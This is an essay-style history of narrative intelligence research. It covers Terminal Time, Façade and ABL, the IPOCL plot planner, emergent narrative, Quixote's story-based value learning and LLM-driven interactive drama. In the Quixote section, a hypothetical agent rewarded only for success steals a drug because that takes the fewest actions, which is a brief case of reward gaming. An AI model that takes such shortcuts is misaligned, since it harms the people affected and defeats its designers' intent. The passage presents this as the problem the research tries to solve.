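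The first answers select a theme (gender, race, technology, class or religion) and determine whether the history tells of progress or decline. Later answers refine the theme, may add a second, and may reverse the direction. The program represents each bias as a tree of *rhetorical goals*, the points the history is meant to demonstrate. The "anti-religious rationalist", for instance, has the goal of showing that religion is bad, with narrower goals below it, such as showing that religion causes war or persecutes thinkers. Mateas and colleagues adapted these trees from Politics, a program by Jaime Carbonell, who had worked on biased understanding in Schank's group at Yale.

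The program then builds each six-minute section in four steps:

1. It searches a store of historical events for any that could serve the current goals. To find a persecuted thinker, it looks for an event that includes an execution and the creation of ideas that conflict with a religion. The story of Giordano Bruno, a philosopher whom the Catholic Church executed, passes this test.
2. It slants each event by selecting facts and putting them in order. To show that religion causes war, it describes the person who called for the war and their faith, then the war's religious aim, something that happened in the fighting, and the outcome.
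3. It looks for a roughly chronological sequence of slanted events that it can join with linking sentences. "Yet progress doesn't always yield satisfaction" can join the benefits of technology to the harm it has done.
4. It turns the sequence into narration, which a synthetic voice reads over matching film clips and music.

The tests are crude. The one that finds Bruno doesn't check who ordered the execution or why, so it would also accept a heretical philosopher whom a king had hanged for theft. The test works because the store held only 134 events in 2000, and the people who wrote those events knew what the tests would look for. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.4*, pointed out that they could have labelled each event with the goals it served. They chose the more elaborate method because they considered the program's structure part of the artwork, a caricature of how institutions make documentaries.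 When Mateas first presented the program to a technical audience, several people asked whether it modelled real historians.

The bias becomes more obvious as the film approaches the present. In one performance, while cheerful music played, the narrator called the torture of Tibetan monks unfortunate but sometimes necessary in the fight against religious intolerance. Wardrip-Fruin noted that the program models ideology but not irony, so only the authors and the audience see the irony.

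Audiences usually saw two performances in a row, as Wardrip-Fruin did at the 1999 symposium. The artists reported that people tended to answer honestly the first time and playfully the second, trying out other beliefs to see what history they would get. This suggests audiences understood how their answers affected the film. The artists also hoped to make people question the authority of real documentaries, but the playful answers are not evidence that they did.

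### Stories about research and social life

Other contributors studied the stories that people tell without a machine's help. Mateas and Sengers cited Agre, Warren Sack and Sengers for the idea that AI researchers' accounts of their own progress can cause systematic problems, and that examining these accounts can lead to new kinds of research. Sengers' comparison of AI with factory management is one example. Agre's chapter is about writing and representation, meaning the form in which a person or program holds knowledge. A reader has to work out what a text means in the situation at hand, which is a problem for the view that knowledge is text stored in the head.

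Sack's Conversation Map analyses the messages in a large online discussion and shows who responds to whom and which themes connect them. Sack treats a shared story as spread across many people's messages, with no single author controlling it. Montfort praised Sack's chapter for explaining both the linguistic analysis and the critical reasons for the project.

Kerstin Dautenhahn argued that storytelling developed as relationships within groups of human ancestors became more complicated and individuals needed to communicate about one another. She also argued that people, and possibly other animals, shape their experience through stories about their own and others' pasts.

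### What the editors chose

Only part of this discussion reached the book. It includes Lang's paper, retitled "Story grammars: Return of a theory", as well as Crawford's, Stern's and the one on Agneta and Frida.

One of the chapters the editors added, Bruner's "The narrative construction of reality", presented the psychology behind Sengers' chapter. Mateas and Sengers grouped Lang's grammar with two documentary systems, Terminal Time and Sheldon Schiffer's system about a band, in the part on story generation.

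Of the six views of a story, only Lang's and Crawford's have their own chapters in the book. The editors also left out Nicolas Szilas's paper on interactive drama. They may have omitted Young's paper because it was a short extended abstract, and Bailey's because it described unfinished work. The book therefore has no chapter on repairing a plot that the user has upset, or on letting a plot emerge from the characters, though later researchers pursued both.

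## What did later research on interactive stories and characters take from it?

Later work on computer characters often resembles something from the 1999 symposium or the 2003 book. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because people who face the same problem often find the same answer. The evidence is stronger when there is a record that the later researchers cited the symposium or the book, took part in them, or built on the same software. Work without such a link is better described as a parallel development.

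### Meetings and citations

When Montfort asked in 2003 whether NI had already served its purpose, Mateas promised to make sure there would be more meetings. In November 2007 he attended a symposium on Intelligent Narrative Technologies near Washington, DC. About 60 people came, but artists and writers were scarcer than in 1999. In *Intelligent Narrative Technologies 2007*, Stern singled out a talk by Beth Cardier on how a fiction writer works, and called Cardier one of the few people there who thought as an artist. Yet a panel Mateas moderated agreed that sophisticated interactive drama would need trained artists who could program, however good the authoring tools became.

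The 1999 symposium may also have helped to start AAAI's conference on AI and interactive entertainment, founded in 2005. Riedl (2012), in *Interactive Narrative*, traced the conference to symposia and workshops that began in 1999. Riedl didn't name them, and AAAI also held symposia on AI in games, so Narrative Intelligence was at most one of the events that led to the conference.

The book's citation record is modest. In July 2024 the publisher's page listed 39 citing publications, two of them co-written by Sengers, with a warning that the list might be incomplete. The count may also miss researchers who cited the 1999 papers instead, as Riedl did.

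Work on subjects other than interactive stories has cited individual chapters. The introduction had six recorded citations by March 2026, including in articles on educational games and on games that promote health. Agre's chapter had three. One was by Simon Penny, the artist whose robot Sengers had contrasted with her lamp. Another was in a 2025 work by Luke Munn and Adarsh Badri about MetaCLIP, a method of choosing images and captions for training AI models.

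### Façade

*Façade*, an interactive drama by Mateas and Stern, is the later work most clearly linked to the symposium, but it is better evidence of the Oz Project's influence. Both makers contributed to the 1999 symposium, but they had met at a different one two years earlier, and their software came from Oz. The player of *Façade* gets caught up in the quarrels of a couple, Grace and Trip. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Drama, Art and Artificial Intelligence*, Mateas (2002) called it the first published system to combine believable agents, drama management and some processing of the player's language.

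Grace and Trip run in ABL (A Behavior Language), which extends Hap. In both languages, the program keeps a character's current goals and behaviours in a tree. It repeatedly updates the tree to account for finished actions and changes in the world, then runs the available step with the highest priority. If several steps tie, it prefers one from the activity under way, which reduces needless switching.

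Hap had no built-in way to coordinate two characters. Mateas's example was Follow the Leader, the woggles' game that Sengers had also used. If the follower stopped to deal with something else, the leader would eventually give up and do other things. The follower had no such time limit, so it would come back and copy a woggle that was no longer playing.

ABL's *joint goals* prevent this. A woggle that wants to lead sends the other a message that it intends to start the game. The other looks for a suitable behaviour of its own and may refuse, for instance because somebody has just been picking on it. The game begins only when both agree. They also leave it together, so if a third woggle frightens the follower, the program suspends the game for both.

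One character may also need to do two things at once. Trip might be mixing a drink when he has to deliver a line and gesture with both hands. In *Façade*, each behaviour requests the parts of the body it needs, such as an arm, the eyes or the voice, and a behaviour with a higher priority can take them from one with a lower priority.

The plot consists of *beats*, a term from dramatic writing for the smallest units of dramatic action, such as a short exchange of dialogue. Each beat contains the behaviours the characters need to perform it and information about where it fits in a developing plot. The drama manager uses this information to choose the next beat as the drama runs. The story design also includes two changing values, tension and affinity (roughly, whose side the player is on).

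When a new beat begins, the characters' available behaviours change. Mateas called such characters "weakly autonomous". Unlike Aylett's characters, they don't have to produce a story by acting on their own, but somebody has to write the material for every beat. Riedl noted that *Façade*'s approach requires an extensive library of plans.

In his thesis's section on future work, Mateas explained how ABL could support Sengers' transitions and proposed an extension. Sengers had noticed that animators also show the audience when a group is about to change what it is doing, but the Expressivator had no support for this. Joint goals were a natural place to add it, because the program already keeps track of invitations and replies. A woggle could visibly consider an invitation to play before accepting or refusing. If it refused without any sign, viewers might think it hadn't noticed. The thesis is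 good evidence that Mateas took Sengers' idea seriously, but he had not yet built this part.

### Plots whose characters have reasons

Young, who had presented plot as a planning problem in 1999, continued that work with Mark Riedl. Riedl and Young's *Narrative Planning* (2010) cited Mateas and Sengers' symposium introduction, Aylett's paper and a later paper by Sengers. They took the term "agent schizophrenia" from Sengers to describe the erratic behavior of characters when a planner ignores their goals.

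An ordinary planner searches for any sequence of possible actions that leads to the ending an author wants. If the author wants the king dead and the princess locked in a tower, the planner may have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in. Both actions are possible, but a reader can't tell why she takes them.

Riedl and Young's planner, IPOCL, separates the author's goal from the characters' goals. It groups actions into *frames of commitment*, each of which records a character, something that character wants, and the actions the character takes to get it. An earlier event must give the character a reason to want it. Every action in a finished plan must be possible when it happens. It must also belong to a frame, unless it is something that needs no intention, such as an accident.

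The planner, IPOCL, works backwards from the ending. In one trial, Riedl and Young asked it for a story in which King Jafar marries Jasmine and a genie dies. IPOCL started with the wedding, which both partners have to want. Jafar wants to marry Jasmine because he falls in love when he sees her, and she wants to marry him because the genie puts a love spell on her. The genie needs a reason too, so Jafar commands it to cast the spell. To command the genie, Jafar needs its lamp, so he orders the knight Aladdin to fetch it. Aladdin later kills the genie because it looks threatening.

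IPOCL needed help to find these motives, so Riedl and Young gave it a list of goals they considered reasonable for each character and heavily penalised any others. Even then, the successful plan was the 1,398,640th in the search. The method saves an author from writing the plot but still requires a good deal of the author's judgement about the characters.

Riedl and Young then ran the kind of comparison that Sengers had planned. They randomly assigned 32 students on a game design course to read either IPOCL's story or one that an ordinary planner had made from the same starting point. In the ordinary version, Aladdin still fetches the lamp and kills the genie, but nobody orders him to go and nothing makes him feel threatened. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good), the students rated possible answers to questions such as why Aladdin killed the dragon guarding the lamp. Riedl and Young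 used QUEST, a psychological model of how readers answer questions about stories, to predict which answers people would find good or poor.

| Average rating | IPOCL's story | Ordinary planner's story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that QUEST predicted to be good | 3.20 | 2.99 |
| Answers that QUEST predicted to be poor | 1.19 | 1.30 |

Both differences were in the expected direction, but they were small. The difference for poor answers was statistically significant at the 5% level, while the one for good answers narrowly missed it (p < 0.0585). Riedl and Young called this strong evidence that IPOCL's story was easier to understand, which seems too generous. They tested only one story of each kind, and IPOCL's was longer. It also stated some motives outright, in sentences such as "Aladdin wants the genie to die," so the students may simply have remembered what they had read. Riedl and Young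 expected the same result without those sentences, but they didn't test this.

Readers of the ordinary story varied much more in how they rated the good answers. Riedl and Young found that people were likely to accept a reason for an action if nothing in the story counted against it, so readers were again supplying their own connections.

IPOCL also can't produce a story in which a character tries and fails. Characters achieve every goal they act on, so a hero can defeat a villain only after the villain has got what he wanted. Researchers still work on planned stories. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026), on the conflict between an author's plot and a player's freedom, cites several papers by Riedl and Young and one co-written by Szilas, whose symposium paper Mateas and Sengers left out of the book.

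### From simulated events to stories

Emergent narrative became the main alternative to drama management. Riedl sorted AI systems for interactive stories into these two groups in 2012 and cited Aylett's 1999 paper as a source for the emergent kind. Aylett also worked with Ana Paiva and others on FearNot!, an educational game they demonstrated at the 2007 symposium, where Sandy Louchart described how its characters could choose an action partly by considering how they would feel if somebody did the same to them.

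In *Curating Simulated Storyworlds*, a dissertation whose committee Mateas chaired, Ryan (2018) argued that builders of emergent systems often mistake a simulation's raw events, or a log of them, for a story. Those events almost always lack a story's structure, so somebody has to select from them, make a narrative out of the selection and present it to an audience. Ryan called this *curation*.

Ryan used the idea to explain why the same approach had produced both very successful games, such as *The Sims* and *Dwarf Fortress*, and famous failures, including, in Ryan's view, TALE-SPIN. Players of the successful games do the curating themselves. One player, Tim Denee, turned the events of a *Dwarf Fortress* session into a comic. People weren't willing to make that effort for the failures. This leaves open why they were willing to do it for the successful games. Part of the answer may be that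 some simulations are boring, the first fault on Ryan's list.

Ryan also thought that emergent stories appeal to people the way nonfiction does, because the events really happened in the simulated world. If so, designers have a reason to select events afterwards instead of steering them as they happen. This view also gives the audience's own narrative intelligence a large role, as Mateas and Sengers did in 1999.

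Ryan explored whether a program could do the curating with three simulations and a work based on each: a generated encyclopedia, a live performance called *Bad News*, and a planned podcast series. In *Bad News*, players talked to a human actor while Ryan exchanged messages with the actor from behind the scenes, so people still did at least some of the curating.

### Stories as lessons in human values

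Riedl's 2016 paper on computational narrative intelligence suggested that an AI system that understood stories might learn a culture's values from them, which Riedl called "machine enculturation". Nobody can write out all the values and customs a system would need to behave acceptably among people, but every culture has stories in which characters act on its values. Stories also have an advantage over watching people, since a writer can reveal what a character is thinking.

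Written stories also have drawbacks as teaching material, because writers leave out what their readers already know and tend to choose unusual events. A reporter covering a bank robbery, for example, concentrates on what made it different from others. Riedl suggested asking many people to describe typical events instead.

The paper cites the Bruner essay that Mateas and Sengers had reprinted, but not their book or either editor, so the documented influence here is Bruner's. Riedl did know of their work, since he and Young had cited the symposium introduction six years earlier.

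Riedl and Harrison (2016) described a first attempt, a system called Quixote, in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. Quixote takes simple stories that many people have written about the same kind of situation and combines them into a plot graph of the events and the order in which they can happen. It then rewards a learning agent for acting as people do in the stories. In Riedl's example, an agent has to bring home a drug. If only success counts, the agent might steal the drug, because stealing takes the fewest actions. Harrison and Riedl (2016) also tried the method in a simulated bank robbery in *Learning From Stories*.

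Georgia Tech's 2016 announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, presented Quixote as an answer to how robots can learn ethical behaviour. Riedl was more careful, explaining in remarks reproduced in a discussion post on the website GreaterWrong that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. The difference matters in situations the stories don't cover, because a preference for the usual steps at a pharmacy may not help the agent anywhere else.

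*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) raised a related objection, that stories may not be detailed enough to teach something as complicated as driving. Villota-Cuásquer's *De fábulas y autómatas* (2023) cites both Mateas and Sengers' introduction and Riedl and Harrison's paper. Villota-Cuásquer considered stories a workable approach but doubted that a machine could truly understand them without a body and a life of its own. The point about detail is more damaging for Quixote, because an agent can't follow customs that the stories never mention, whereas it can follow the customs of a pharmacy without understanding stories as people do.

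Later researchers looked for cheaper and clearer material. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) noted that Quixote's method was expensive because people still had to write stories specially for it. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) draws on a feature in the children's magazine *Highlights*, in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus badly. The contrast is useful because most fiction doesn't label bad behaviour so plainly.

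### Characters played by language models

Grace and Trip could speak only lines written for them. A language model can generate new lines, but a designer still has to steer them towards a story. *OPEN-THEATRE* (2025), a toolkit for interactive dramas, uses a script divided into scenes. Each scene specifies its background, the characters' motives and the plotlines to complete before the next scene begins. In one example, a typhoon has trapped the characters in a station waiting room, and the script requires a woman named Masako to hand out towels. If the player asks why she seems nervous, she can respond without abandoning the plot.

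These scenes serve some of the same functions as *Façade*'s beats, though the similarity doesn't establish influence. *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (2025) cites a paper that Mateas published in 2000 as the source of its two main criteria, immersion and agency. Its method, *plot-based reflection*, analyses the characters' memories of the player, then adapts the plot or adds to it so that the characters respond better to what the player is trying to do. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) cites a study of drama management that Mateas co-wrote and a game architecture from Young's group. All of these citations are to work on interactive drama, not to the 2003 book.

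*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a study called Player-Driven Emergence, in which researchers used the language model GPT-4 to turn the conversations of 28 players into graphs of events. When they inspected the graphs, they found events that went beyond the premise the authors had written. This is some evidence that players and improvising characters can produce new story material together, though unplanned events don't necessarily make a good story.

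In another study, ten people played a detective game by voice, with prompts that constrained the characters either heavily or lightly. Their ratings after a first play did not differ reliably between the two versions, but ten players are too few to show that the designer's degree of control over the characters doesn't matter.

GenFlora, a study with 72 participants, separately varied whether generated objects did anything in the game and whether the characters' dialogue responded to the player and to those objects. Each participant tried all four combinations. According to the survey, the study shows that these features had effects within its short tasks, but not that generative characters are better in general.
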